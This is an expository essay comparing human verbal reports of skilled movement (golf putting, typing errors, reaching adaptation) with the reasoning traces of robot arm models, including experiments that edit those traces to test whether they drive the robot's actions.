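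In another experiment, 80 people who had never played golf learned to putt either from long distances, where they missed often, or from short distances, where they rarely missed. Those who missed often tried more strategies that they could later put into words. Writing about their putting for three minutes held them back on the next set of putts, but it had no significant effect on the people who had rarely missed. Verbal overshadowing predicts the opposite pattern, because the people who rarely missed had learned more that they couldn't put into words. The evidence is not strong, though, because the harm was not statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for the different practice distances.

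### Golfers who think aloud

Researchers often study thinking by asking people to say their thoughts as they have them. If describing a skill generally damaged it, this method should make skilled golfers putt worse. Whitehead, Taylor and Polman (2015), in *Examination of the suitability of collecting in event cognitive processes*, tested 30 skilled golfers and 30 novices, who each made 30 putts from three metres. A third of the participants putted in silence, a third said what they were thinking between strokes, and a third also explained their thoughts.

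The skilled golfers holed an average of 9.4 putts in silence, 12.3 when thinking aloud and 11.2 when explaining. The novices holed 3.7, 6.6 and 7.3. None of the differences between the speaking conditions was statistically significant, but they were in the opposite direction to what explicit monitoring predicts. With ten golfers in each group, the experiment could have missed some harm. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations puts the effect of explaining on skilled golfers between about three putts worse and six putts better (95% range).

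Arsal and colleagues used a more sensitive design, in which each of 52 golfers putted both silently and while thinking aloud. When thinking aloud, they talked until the club hit the ball. This did not significantly change how many putts they holed, but it slowed them from 17.9 to 22.4 seconds per putt.

Skilled golfers also voiced more relevant thoughts per putt, about six against four for the less skilled golfers, and the difference grew on longer putts. This counts against the idea that skill simply means putting without thinking. The skilled golfers voiced roughly 1.5 thoughts per putt about strategy, such as how far away the hole was and how hard to hit the ball, against 0.7 for the less skilled. They did not talk significantly more about the mechanics of the stroke, which came up less than once per putt in both groups. *Expertise in green reading* found a similar pattern when 12 professionals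 and 12 amateurs walked from the tee to the green and putted from short, medium and long distances. On the green, the professionals talked more about their plans and the amateurs more about technique.

The experiments can all be right because the golfers attended to different things. Those who thought aloud chose to talk about the slope and the distance. Beilock's golfers had to attend to the club, and Flegal and Anderson's had to recall every detail of what they had done. Explicit monitoring theory predicts that attention to the mechanics harms performance, and skilled golfers mostly avoid the mechanics when they choose their own words.

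Highly skilled golfers seem to think about technique more under pressure. For *Evidence for Skill Level Differences in the Thought Processes of Golfers* (2016), Whitehead, Taylor and Polman had eight highly skilled and eight moderately skilled golfers think aloud during a practice round and during a competition with cash prizes. In the competition, the highly skilled golfers became more likely to voice technical rules, especially when putting. Masters would expect this, but it doesn't show that the rules caused any missed putts, because a golfer who has started to miss may well begin thinking about technique as a result.

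Some philosophers reject the idea that experts do best when they don't think. Barbara Montero, a former ballet dancer, argues in *Thought in Action* (2016) that experts commonly think about what they are doing, including the details of their movements, and that this usually doesn't hurt them. Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain take a middle position. As Arsal and colleagues summarise it, skilled people need conscious control mainly for strategy, because it has to change with the situation, and less for the mechanics, which stay fairly constant. An experienced driver, for example, brakes without much thought but still has to think about what the traffic ahead will do. *Putting Pressure on Theories of Choking* adds that choking may sometimes come from neither distraction nor self-monitoring, so evidence against one of these isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

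Verbal reports that don't harm performance may still be incomplete. In a second experiment, Whitehead and colleagues had six golfers explain their thoughts aloud over six holes and interviewed them 10 minutes, 24 hours and 48 hours later. Only 38% to 41% of the considerations matched between play and the interviews, and the match was little better after 10 minutes than after 48 hours. The golfers had talked much more about their score and their preparations while playing than they did afterwards. Some of the mismatch may come from the classification of remarks, since two researchers agreed only 71% of the time when classifying the same sample. Still, an explanation given soon after a shot can leave out much of what the player said while preparing it.

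### How large and reliable the harm is

The best-supported finding is that experienced golfers putt worse while attending to a part of the stroke that an experimenter has chosen. In the 2002 experiment, they putted 1.26 standard deviations worse when attending to the club than when listening for tones, which is a large effect. Beilock and Gray (2012), in *From attentional control to attentional spillover*, again found that experts putted least accurately when they had to attend to the stroke.

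The evidence that describing a putt harms the next one is much weaker. It consists of one striking result, one failure to repeat it and one small success. In both studies that found harm, amateurs putted immediately after five minutes of intensive description. The harm is probably real under those conditions, but nobody has shown that it lasts or that it affects professionals. Ordinary thinking aloud takes time but has no other clear drawback.

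*Motor learning in golf* (Barzyk and Gruber, 2024) gives further reason for caution. It reviewed 52 randomised trials of ways to learn golf skills and found that more than half were too small to detect their effects reliably. Most of the trials tested novices on simple putts.

Small trials are especially misleading if journals mostly publish the successful ones. In *Reporting bias, not external focus* (2024), Brad McKay and colleagues reanalyzed experiments on whether people move better when they attend to a movement's effect, such as the path of the ball, than when they attend to their own body. Earlier reviews had found a clear advantage for attending to the effect. After correcting for publication bias, McKay and colleagues estimated this advantage at 0.01 standard deviations for immediate performance and 0.15 for later retention. Attending to the body is not quite the same as monitoring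 a stroke step by step, but studies of the two use similar methods and often cite each other. There are too few experiments on describing a putt for a similar correction to be very informative.

### What carries over to machines

Describing a skill need not harm an embodied agent's performance the way it harmed the golfers'. A separate program can copy the policy's internal values and translate them into text without interrupting or changing the policy. The policy's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while it runs, so describing one movement cannot damage the learned skill it uses for the next.

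Flawed text can make an agent's movements worse if the policy takes that text as input, as models that write a reasoning trace before moving usually do. Some robot policies skip the reasoning at run time, which removes both this risk and the delay of generating the text.

Language models, like people, can do worse at some tasks when they reason in words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues chose six tasks on which deliberation makes people worse, and compared models that reasoned in writing with models that answered directly. In one task, the models saw strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether new strings followed the same rules. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, scored 36 percentage points lower than GPT-4o did when answering directly. These are different models, so the gap may not be due to the reasoning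 alone. But written reasoning also made vision-language models worse at matching faces, much as describing a face makes people worse at recognizing it.

On three of the six tasks, reasoning did not consistently hurt the models. Liu and colleagues suggest that the parallel between people and models fails where the harm to people comes from a limit that models don't share, such as a small working memory. So whatever spoils a golfer's putt may not spoil a robot's movement.

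*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes related problems in more recent models, such as Claude Opus 4, which became less accurate on some tasks when they reasoned longer. In one task, a simple counting question included irrelevant numbers, which misled some models more the longer they reasoned. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results show that reasoning can do harm but not how often it does so today. None of the tasks involved controlling a movement either.

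For robots, the more certain drawback is delay. Thinking aloud added 4.6 seconds to each putt, which did no harm because the ball was stationary. The simulated tests of computing delay showed that delay does matter when a robot is reaching for a moving object.

Training can also create a conflict, because the same network may have to learn both to write and to move. Zhongyi Zhou, Yichen Zhu and colleagues report in *ChatVLA* (2025) that training on robot movements can overwrite what a model has learned about images and text, and that training on both kinds of data together can make the two tasks interfere with each other. They reduced the problem by teaching control first, adding image and text data later, and giving the two tasks partly separate weights. Yet in the *TacitVLA* experiments, learning to write reasoning text improved movement. Whether learning to explain helps or harms a policy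 therefore seems to depend on how it is trained.

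## Skilled typing: reports that follow the screen and fingers that do not

Typing is useful for checking what people say about single movements, because a computer can record every keystroke and also show typists something other than what they typed. In 2010 the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump used such altered displays to compare what typists say about their errors with how their fingers respond to them.

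### An outer loop for words and an inner loop for keys

Logan and Crump explain skilled typing with two control loops. The outer loop takes the next word from a page, or from the sentence the typist is composing, passes it to the inner loop and checks the result on the screen. The inner loop turns the word into letters and the letters into finger movements, which it checks by the feel of the fingers and keys. At 72 words a minute, a typist presses about six keys a second, but the outer loop has to supply only about one word.

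The division comes with practice. *Typing expertise in a large student population* (2022) explains that novices rely on working memory from planning a word to striking the keys, while experts' keystrokes run automatically.

On this account, the outer loop doesn't need information about which hand types which letter, so a typist who suddenly needs it should have trouble getting it. Logan and Crump tested this in *The Left Hand Doesn't Know What the Right Hand Is Doing* (2009) by asking skilled typists to type only the letters that belong to one hand. For the left hand, "plane" becomes "ae". The typists typed much more slowly and made more errors.

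Having to think about their hands disrupted the typists' typing, not leaving letters out. When colour marked the letters to type, typists could leave out the others without thinking about their hands, and their typing was not disrupted. They got worse when they did have to think about their hands, even on words with no letters to leave out. Logan and Crump suggest that the outer loop had to monitor the inner loop, and slowed it down to leave time to stop the wrong hand. This fits the explicit monitoring account of why golfers putted worse while attending to the club.

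### Where the keys are

Typists also have trouble saying where the keys are. For *Do You Know Where Your Fingers Have Been?* (2010), Xianyun Liu, Crump and Logan asked skilled typists to judge the direction from one key to another. Some imagined the keyboard, some could look at it, and some typed the two letters before answering. Those who imagined the keyboard were slower and less accurate than the other two groups. The same happened in a second experiment, in which typists had to place one key at the right distance and angle from another. Typing the letters evidently gave people information they couldn't get by thinking about the keyboard.

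In a later experiment by Kristy Snyder, Logan and others, 100 people who typed 72 words a minute on average had 80 seconds to fill in a blank keyboard. They placed about 15 of the 26 letters correctly, according to Vanderbilt University (2013). When the researchers asked about one key at a time, they were right 79% of the time, but they hit the right key 94% of the time when typing.

Fifteen correct letters is a poor score for people who use the keyboard every day, but someone who arranged the 26 letters at random would get only one right on average. Typists therefore have some declarative knowledge of the keyboard, though much less than their typing would suggest.

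One explanation is that typists once knew the layout and forgot it as typing became automatic. This would fit Anderson's theory that people first learn skills as facts. To test this, Snyder and colleagues trained typists on Dvorak, an unfamiliar arrangement of the keys, and tested them while the skill was still new. The typists could state the Dvorak layout no better than the ordinary one. This suggests that people may never learn many of the key positions as facts. However, these learners could already type, so they may have needed fewer facts than a beginner.

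In the 2010 experiments on errors, typists made definite claims about what they had just done, and the claims were often wrong. This is more troubling than when a typist leaves a key blank, because a blank is not a false claim.

### Errors that the computer inserted or corrected

In *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists* (2010), Logan and Crump showed typists one word at a time, and the letters appeared on the screen as they typed. On 6% of trials, the computer secretly inserted an error into a correctly typed word. It also secretly corrected about 45% of the errors that typists made. The computer recorded the time of each keystroke, because people usually slow down after making an error.

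In the first of three experiments, people typed and the researchers questioned them only at the end. In the second, the typists had to say after each word whether they had typed it correctly.

| What the typist typed | What the screen showed | What the typist usually reported | What the fingers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right word | The right word | Correct | Kept their pace |
| An error | The error | Error | Slowed down |
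| The right word | An inserted error | Error | Kept their pace |
| An error | The right word | Correct | Slowed down |

Typists' reports matched what was on the screen, while their fingers responded to the keys they had actually pressed. The typists took the blame for errors the computer had inserted and the credit for words it had corrected, which Logan and Crump call an illusion of authorship. Logan and Crump conclude that people detect typing errors in two separate ways. An outer loop compares the screen with the intended word, and an inner loop detects wrong keystrokes directly.

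The interviews after the first experiment are harder to interpret. The researchers began with a vague question about the kinds of errors people had made, then asked outright whether they had noticed the computer correcting some of them. National Geographic's *Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing* reports that even then, about 20% had noticed nothing unusual. The other 80% or so said they had noticed something. Some of them may have been suspicious while typing, but others may have agreed only because the question gave away the trick.

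The second experiment avoids this problem because typists reported after every word, but it has another. A typist who sees a misspelt word and answers "error" may just mean that the word on the screen is wrong, which is true. The typists had no reason to think that whether they had pressed a wrong key was a separate question.

In the third experiment, Logan and Crump therefore told typists that the computer would insert some errors and correct others. After each word, the typists chose one of four answers: correct, my error, inserted error or corrected error. They now distinguished their own errors from inserted ones much better, but still reported many corrected errors as words they had typed correctly. Their fingers again slowed only after errors the typists had actually made.

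This limits what the first two experiments can show. Typists can access at least some information about their keystrokes when they know they need it, and much of the illusion comes from their reasonable assumption that a computer displays what they type. The corrected errors may have remained hard to identify because typists who see a correct word have no reason to wonder what their fingers did.

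### Right about the word, wrong about the fingers

These experiments show that a report can be accurate about the goal but wrong about the execution. A typist who says "that word came out wrong" after an inserted error is right about the word. If they add "because I hit the wrong key", that reason is plausible but false.

A much larger set of errors gives this idea mixed support. In *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, Pinet and Nozari (2022) analysed nearly 15,000 errors by people who heard words of seven or eight letters and had 1.8 seconds to type each one. The typists saw their own letters appear, unaltered by the computer, and then had to say whether they had made an error, including any they had corrected.

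Typists sometimes pressed backspace, changed a letter and then reported no error. In the first of two studies, this happened in 19% of the trials with a backspace. The figure was 10% in the second, where typists had to type out their answer so that they couldn't press the wrong button by accident. If they had used backspace but denied making an error, they were then asked whether they had tried to correct one, and they still said no 61% of the time.

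Typists failed to report 23% of the corrections that produced the right word, but only 11% of those that didn't. Seeing the right word may make typists forget the error. Pinet and Nozari prefer a different explanation, in which errors occur when two letters are active in the typist's mind at once. If the intended letter is the only strong competitor, it can replace the wrong one quickly, before the error draws the typist's attention. If there are several competitors, choosing between them takes longer, so the typist is more likely to notice, and the result is more likely to be wrong.

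The timing fits this explanation, though the differences are small. After a backspace, typists took an average of 164 ms to press the next key when they didn't report the correction and 182 ms when they did. Keystroke timing before the error and after the repair did not differ significantly between reported and unreported corrections.

Typists might also have been aware of a correction and forgotten it a second or two later. Pinet and Nozari argue against this by noting that people remember the beginning and end of a sequence best, whereas corrections there went unreported at least as often as those in the middle. But that pattern comes from memory for lists, and memory for one's own corrections might work differently. Typists may also have answered carelessly, since in the second study they claimed to have attempted a correction in 825 trials in which they never pressed backspace. But carelessness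 alone wouldn't easily explain why the unreported corrections were faster and more successful.

These results are a problem for the part of Logan's theory that says a typist repairs an error by restarting the word from the outer loop, which requires deliberate control. If people can make some repairs without noticing, the inner loop must be able to do more than execute commands from the outer loop. Typists still reported most of their repairs, so they are usually aware of them.

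People's reports about the goal shouldn't be trusted too much either, because their reports about the outcome of a fast task can clearly be incomplete. When typists left an error uncorrected, they failed to report it 36% of the time in the first study and 44% in the second, even though they could see what they were typing. Some of the unreported errors may be unfinished words, which the researchers counted as errors but typists who ran out of time may not have.

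### Slowing as evidence of an error

Behaviour can also be a better guide to what happened than the person's report. In Logan and Crump's experiments, typists slowed down after real errors but not after inserted ones, even when their answers did not distinguish the two.

Surprise at the screen can't explain the slowing. In 2009, Wim Notebaert and colleagues found that people slow down after rare events in general, including rare correct answers. The inserted errors were also rare, but typists didn't slow down after them, even though they reported seeing them.

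In *Watch what you type*, Snyder, Logan and Yamaguchi tested whether the slowing depends on sight. Skilled typists typed with or without their letters appearing on the screen, and with their hands visible or covered by a box. They reported their errors less accurately without the letters on the screen, but slowed down after errors by about the same amount in every condition. This is good evidence that the reports and the slowing draw on different information.

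It is less certain that the slowing means the inner loop has detected an error. Real errors tend to happen when typing is already going badly. In Pinet and Nozari's data, people took 392 ms to begin words they went on to mistype and 318 ms to begin words they typed correctly. The wrong keystroke was also slow, taking 235 ms compared with 172 ms for the keystrokes before it. Logan and Crump's inserted errors, by contrast, appeared in words the typist had typed correctly. Some of the difference in slowing could therefore come from the difficulty of the word.

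This matters less if the goal is only to tell whether a real error occurred, since slowness would be informative either way. But the results are averages over many words, and a single slow keystroke might just mean that the typist was unsure of a spelling. Slowing also can't indicate, as a sentence could, which key the typist meant to press or why they missed it.

Brain recordings provide another such signal, the error-related negativity, which is a voltage change that scalp electrodes pick up shortly after an error. Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, points out that it appears even when people are unaware of the error. She was replying to a critic who had cited a meta-analysis which concluded that the signal's size can vary with awareness. Nozari argues that the process behind the signal may itself trigger awareness, in which case stronger signals would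 go with noticed errors. So a non-verbal signal can reveal errors that people don't report, even if it isn't entirely independent of what they notice.

### Why a robot might differ

An embodied agent could make the same mistake as the typists. Suppose a robot arm puts a cup down too close to the edge of a shelf, and a person pushes it back to the right place. If the robot's language model writes a report from the next camera image, it may well describe a successful placement. Researchers could test for this as Logan and Crump did, by changing the outcome while keeping the movement the same. If the robot's account of its movement also changes, that account comes at least partly from the scene.

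The comparison with typists has an important weakness, because engineers can choose how a machine's levels are built and connected. Some robots have a slow level for language and a fast one for movement. Their designers could send motor commands and joint positions to the language level, which would give it information that a typist's outer loop seems to lack. If they sent it only camera images, it would have less information than a typist, who can also feel the keys. Even a good connection wouldn't guarantee accurate reports, because the model would still have to learn to use the information. So we can't infer from the typing experiments how accurate a particular robot's reports will be.

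We should also not expect robots to slow down after errors as typists do. A robot that carries out commands at a fixed rate will normally keep that rate whether or not its last movement failed. Researchers would have to find some other signal in its behaviour or internal values and check it against known errors. Logan and Crump could check typists' slowing in this way because the computer had recorded which keys the typists actually pressed, and a robot can keep a similar record of its commands and movements.

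## Reaching for a shifted target: how much of a correction can be reported

Reaching experiments can show how much of a single movement a person is able to report, which the typing experiments can't, because a typist either reports an error or doesn't. Researchers can measure the direction of a reach in degrees and ask the person to state that direction. They can also compare when the hand changes course with when the person notices why.

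### The hand corrects before the person can speak

Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod (1991), in *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness*, asked people to reach for an object that sometimes changed position just as their hand started moving. Participants had to correct their reach and say "Tah!" as soon as they became aware of the change. Their hands reached peak acceleration after 107 ms when the object moved and after 120 ms when it didn't, so the correction had begun by 107 ms. The "Tah!" came 420 ms after the object moved, more than 300 ms after the correction began.

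Reaching and speaking at the same time did not cause the delay. People corrected just as early when they didn't have to speak, and spoke no sooner when they didn't have to reach. But making a sound takes time, so they probably became aware of the change somewhat before they spoke.

In other experiments, the correction came later. In *No effect of triple-pulse TMS medial to intraparietal sulcus on online correction*, people changed course about 240 ms after the target jumped, during reaches that lasted 439 ms on average. Even so, someone who needed 420 ms to say "Tah!" would be speaking when the reach was nearly over, though this late report could still be true.

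People can also correct for a jump that they never notice. *Automatic online control of motor adjustments in reaching and grasping* (Gaveau, Pisella and colleagues, 2013) describes experiments from 1986 in which the target moved while people's eyes were moving towards it. The brain partly suppresses vision during these eye movements, and the eyes normally land about 10% short of a target, so people mistake a small extra error for an ordinary miss. Nobody could report that the target had moved. Yet their hands, which they couldn't see, ended up shifted by the same distance as the target, and the reaches took no longer than usual. They could truthfully say that they had pointed at the target, but they couldn't report the correction because they were unaware of it.

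Some corrections go against the person's intentions. In 2000, Laure Pisella and colleagues asked people to point quickly at a target and to stop if it jumped. Fast reaches often veered towards the new position anyway, presumably because the correction started before the decision to stop could take effect. This didn't happen when the signal to stop was a change of colour. Pisella also tested a patient with damage to the posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain, on both sides. According to *Obstacle avoidance and smooth trajectory control*, this patient tended to point at the target's old position and then correct the error with a second movement. The fast corrections therefore seem to depend on this region.

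People sincerely planned to stop if the target jumped, but that plan did not determine what their hand did. If they had been asked for their plan before the reach, their honest answer would have wrongly predicted the movement.

### Misreporting the path of one's own hand

People in these experiments were late to notice the target, or missed its movement altogether. People can also be wrong about their own hand. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, had 13 people draw lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed a computer's display of the line. On some trials the computer tilted the line by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees, so people had to move their hand the other way to make it look straight.

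They did this consistently, but when asked to state which way their hand had gone, they greatly underestimated how far it had deviated. Nine of the 13 tended to name the wrong side. People did no better in a second session, when they showed the direction by drawing a line with their eyes closed, so difficulty in putting a direction into words can't explain the errors.

People do notice larger deviations. In *Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories*, people walked in virtual reality while the computer altered the path they saw. They began to notice the change at about 15°, and at 30° they accepted the path as their own only 6% of the time. The threshold may differ between walking and drawing, but Fourneret and Jeannerod's result clearly shouldn't be extended to corrections of every size.

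### The rotated cursor

For larger corrections, researchers use a task in which part of the solution is easy to state. A person slides a pen across a tablet from a central point towards a target 7 cm away. A screen hides the hand and shows a cursor at the pen's position. Once the person has had some practice, the computer rotates the cursor's path 45° counterclockwise around the starting point. To hit the target, the person must then move their hand 45° clockwise of it.

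People could learn this by noticing where the cursor goes and deliberately aiming to the other side, which researchers call explicit adaptation. They could also learn it through implicit adaptation, in which the brain recalibrates the link between hand and cursor, so that they aim at the target and the hand goes elsewhere without their knowledge. To detect implicit adaptation, researchers hide the cursor and tell the person to aim straight at the target. Any deviation that remains is called an aftereffect.

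In *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006) put the two kinds of adaptation in conflict. Participants moved the cursor with the wrist and could see eight targets, 45° apart. After one group had made two attempts with the rotation, the researchers explained it to them and told them to aim at the next target clockwise. The group's errors immediately fell to nearly zero.

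Then the errors grew again as the cursor drifted from the correct target towards the one people were aiming at. Mazzoni and Krakauer suggest that the brain predicts that the cursor will go where the person aims, and adjusts the movement when it doesn't. With the strategy, the cursor hit the correct target but landed 45° from the aim, so the brain kept adjusting even though the person was succeeding.

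When these people went back to aiming at the correct target, with the rotation still on, they missed by 19° instead of 45°, so their hands had shifted by about 26° without their intending it. At first, they adapted about as fast as a group who had no strategy. Aiming at the neighbouring target without the rotation left no aftereffect, so the strategy alone can't explain the shift. In interviews, they all said they were frustrated at getting worse, and none had realised that they were getting better at hitting the neighbouring target.

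The strategy is stronger than that paper's title suggests. Taylor and Ivry (2011), in *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, gave people more practice, and after about 100 attempts the drift reversed until the cursor hit the target again. People had adjusted their aim to make up for a shift they didn't know about. Conscious control can cancel the effects of implicit adaptation, even though the person sees only the errors that adaptation causes.

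### Subtracting the stated aim

Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry (2014), in *Explicit and Implicit Contributions to Learning in a Sensorimotor Adaptation Task*, found a way to follow both kinds of adaptation from one reach to the next. They surrounded the target with 63 numbered landmarks, 5.625° apart, and asked people to say before each reach which number they would aim at. They did not tell them about the rotation. If the two kinds of adaptation simply add, then

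hand direction = stated aim + implicit shift

with all angles measured clockwise from the target. The implicit shift is whatever remains after subtracting the stated aim from the hand's direction.

Suppose someone says "three", which is 3 × 5.625° = 16.9° clockwise of the target, and their hand goes 45° clockwise. The cursor hits the target, and the implicit shift is 45° − 16.9° = 28.1°.

After 320 reaches with the rotation, the implicit shift averaged 26.2° for people who saw the cursor only at the end of each reach and 33.9° for people who saw it throughout. In a reach that hit the target, the stated aim would account for the remaining 18.8° and 11.1° of the correction, respectively. People's reports therefore left out more than half of the correction, even though they reported their aim before every reach.

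People's stated aims changed a lot at first, as they tried different directions, and later changed by smaller amounts, while the implicit shift grew slowly and steadily.

The aftereffect measures the implicit shift without relying on what people say, so it can be used to check the subtraction. It was about 4.9° smaller than the subtraction implied. Taylor and colleagues attribute most of the difference to forgetting, since people had a break of about 40 seconds before the test and then reached without seeing the cursor. The two measures agreed only weakly for individuals (r = 0.36), so the method is better at estimating a group's average split than one person's.

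People who stated their aim also took longer to start moving, 1.24 seconds compared with 0.59 seconds for those who didn't. The stated aims were plans made before the movement, so the experiment doesn't show that people can report corrections made during it.

### Whether the two parts add up

The subtraction is valid only if the two parts add. *Measures of Implicit and Explicit Adaptation Do Not Linearly Add* ('t Hart, Taqvi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a 30° rotation by measuring each part separately. Before each training reach, 24 people turned an arrow to show where they would move their hand. Later, with the cursor hidden, they reached both with and without any strategy they had learned. The reaches without the strategy measure the implicit part directly.

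If everyone adapts by the same total amount, a person who aims 10° further should have 10° less implicit adaptation, and a graph of one against the other should have a slope of −1. The measured slope was −0.196, which was not reliably different from zero. The prediction also failed in all 24 groups that the researchers took from earlier experiments. A looser version, which allowed aiming and implicit adaptation to have different weights, succeeded in only five.

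Chen and Taylor (2026), in *Revisiting the explicit-implicit additivity assumption in visuomotor adaptation*, object that the slope doesn't test whether the explicit and implicit parts add. If three people each have an implicit shift of 20° and their aims are 10°, 20° and 30°, they adapt by 30°, 40° and 50° in total. The parts add perfectly for each person, but the slope is zero.

This objection is correct, but it can't fully explain the 2024 result. Total adaptation varied less among those 24 people (standard deviation 2.6°) than their stated aims did (about 5.4°). A rough calculation shows that if the measured parts had added exactly, the slope could not have been shallower than about −0.5. The averages don't add up either, and that evidence doesn't depend on the slope. The table compares them with the averages from Chen and Taylor's own experiment, which used a 45° rotation.

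| Group | Total adaptation | Explicit part | Implicit part | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ‘t Hart and colleagues, people who showed their aim | 26.0° | 3.7° | 11.2° | 11.1° |
| Chen and Taylor, people who showed their aim | 43.8° | 26.2° | 13.2° | 4.4° |
| Chen and Taylor, people who did not | 44.0° | 23.2° | 13.5° | 7.3° |

For the first group, subtracting the aim from the total would give an implicit part of 22.3°, twice the directly measured value. In Chen and Taylor's experiment, the mismatch was smaller but still statistically significant.

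Part of the gap could come from measuring the implicit part in the wrong place or too late. Implicit adaptation is strongest around the direction a person has been aiming, and some of it fades within a minute. Chen and Taylor therefore tested people at their own aiming direction as well as at the original target, with and without a one-minute delay. Neither change significantly affected the gap. But people who aimed further had less implicit adaptation, so the two parts compensate for each other to some extent. Chen and Taylor leave open whether the rest of the gap comes from imprecise measurement, from other kinds of learning that neither measure captures, or from interactions between the two parts.

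### How asking changes the answer

Asking people where they are aiming may also encourage them to aim somewhere else. In the 2014 experiment, the people who had to report their aim changed their reach direction by about 11° or 12° over their first eight reaches with the rotation, while those who didn't have to report it changed by about 5° to 7°. The numbered landmarks may have contributed, since only the people who reported could see them. In the 2024 experiment, being asked to set an arrow seems to have had the same effect on nine of the 24 people as being taught a strategy, and no effect on the other 15.

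The question can also be ambiguous. Chen and Taylor imagine someone who says they are aiming 35° away from the target but can control only 30° of that. The person may not know that the two figures differ, or which one the experimenter wants.

Asking appears to affect the implicit part much less. In the table, the implicit part is almost the same whether or not people showed their aim. ‘t Hart and colleagues found no significant difference in it between people who showed their aim, people the experimenters taught a strategy, and people in neither group. In the 2014 experiment, aftereffects were somewhat smaller among people who reported their aim, but not significantly so. The main risk is therefore that asking makes people use more strategy than they otherwise would.

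### What survives the dispute

People's hands continue to deviate after they have agreed to aim straight at the target, whether or not they reported their aims during training, so the evidence for an implicit part doesn't depend on the subtraction. The implicit part doesn't seem to grow to make up the whole correction with more practice. Wilterson and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, found that it still levelled off when people trained for five days in a row.

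There is also evidence that the stated aim helps to produce the movement. Telling people to drop their strategy tests this counterfactually, much like overwriting the text that a robot acts on. In the 2024 experiment, when people dropped the strategy, their hand direction changed by an extra 1.05° on average for each extra degree of aim they had stated. But stated aims accounted for only about half of the variation in this change between people, and the two measures have agreed less well in some other experiments.

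A single reach can therefore have one part that the person can report faithfully and another that they can neither report nor switch off. Experimenters can measure how large each part is, preferably by testing both directly instead of inferring one by subtraction. The result is approximate and specific to the task. With the same 45° rotation, the average aftereffect was more than 20° in the 2014 experiment but about 13° in Chen and Taylor's.

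## Robot arms that write their reasoning before they move

In the reaching experiments, people's stated aims explained only part of each movement. Researchers can test a robot's stated plan more directly by rewriting it before the robot acts and checking whether the movement changes. They have done this with robot arms that write a reasoning trace before they move.

### What the robot writes

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained OpenVLA to write, before each command, the task in different words, a plan, the current step, the direction to move next, the gripper's position in the image, and the name and position of each object. If the task is to put a carrot in a red bowl, the plan might be to reach the carrot, grasp it, carry it to the bowl and let go. Halfway through, the current step would be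 moving to the bowl, and the direction might be to the right. This text took about 350 tokens, compared with 7 for the command itself.

Software computed each direction in the training text from the arm's recorded movement over the next four time steps. Google's Gemini then used these directions, the instruction and a description of the scene to write the plan, the current step and a brief explanation of each movement. In the training data, "move right" therefore describes what the arm did next, but the explanation is only Gemini's guess at the reason, because the people who steered the robot in the demonstrations wrote none of the text.

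Writing out reasoning before moving improved performance on a real robot arm. Without it, OpenVLA succeeded in 44% of attempts from the usual camera position and 30% from an unfamiliar one. With the full reasoning, it succeeded in 66% and 64%. A version that wrote only about the steps of the task succeeded in 48% in both cases. Much of the benefit therefore came from writing about positions and directions.

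The text also seemed to explain some failures. When the robot had to pick up a screwdriver but reached for a hammer, it had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver in its text. Zawalski and colleagues found that the text and movement often matched, but they warn that the model could write one plan and carry out another.

### Correcting the robot through its text

The researchers also tested whether people could correct the robot by changing its written reasoning. They chose three kinds of task on which it had succeeded only 32% of the time, such as putting a mushroom in a tall cup. A person could interrupt each attempt once and give advice, for example that the screwdriver was in the back right corner. ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning to fit the advice, and the robot used the new version for its next five steps. Success rose to 80%. Models without written reasoning gained less when ChatGPT added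 the same kind of advice to their instructions.

This is good evidence that text can steer the arm, but weaker evidence about the text the robot writes for itself, because the person supplied information the robot lacked and chose the right moment to step in. To find out how much the robot's own text matters, an experimenter has to change that text without giving the robot any other help.

### Swapping the names of objects

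Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, ran such an experiment on a robot-arm model called DeepThinkVLA. The model, whose design comes from *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), writes its reasoning one token at a time and then computes a chunk of commands all at once. In the experiment, each chunk had ten commands, and the model wrote new reasoning before every chunk.

All ten tasks used the same simulated scene, which contained a stove, a cabinet, a bowl and a few other objects. The camera image therefore couldn't show which task the robot had to do. The researchers replaced the object names in a text with other names from a fixed list, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 attempts in each of four conditions.

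| Instruction | Reasoning trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The robot's own | 97.3% |
| Right | The robot's own, with the object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Wrong | The robot's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | The trace the robot writes when the instruction is right | 59.3% |

The last two conditions used the same wrong instructions and starting positions, and differed only in the trace. Restoring the right trace raised success by 47.8 percentage points, and all ten tasks improved. Since only the trace named the original goal, the robot must have got the goal from the trace. This is the kind of change the overwrite test requires, because the robot followed the new text. In the earlier experiment, edits such as "is now not holding" changed the commands, but not consistently in the right direction.

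The content of a wrong trace must matter, not just its strangeness as input. In an earlier round of tests, swapping the object names did more harm than any of the six other edits Trinh and colleagues tried. Those edits included shuffling the sentences and inserting random tokens, and random tokens are much stranger than a fluent sentence about the wrong object.

### Why the right text did not fully repair the movement

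Before running the last condition, Trinh and colleagues predicted that success would be 5 to 15 points lower than with both texts intact. It was 38.0 points lower. They had expected the trace to determine almost entirely which object the robot went for, but it had less influence than that.

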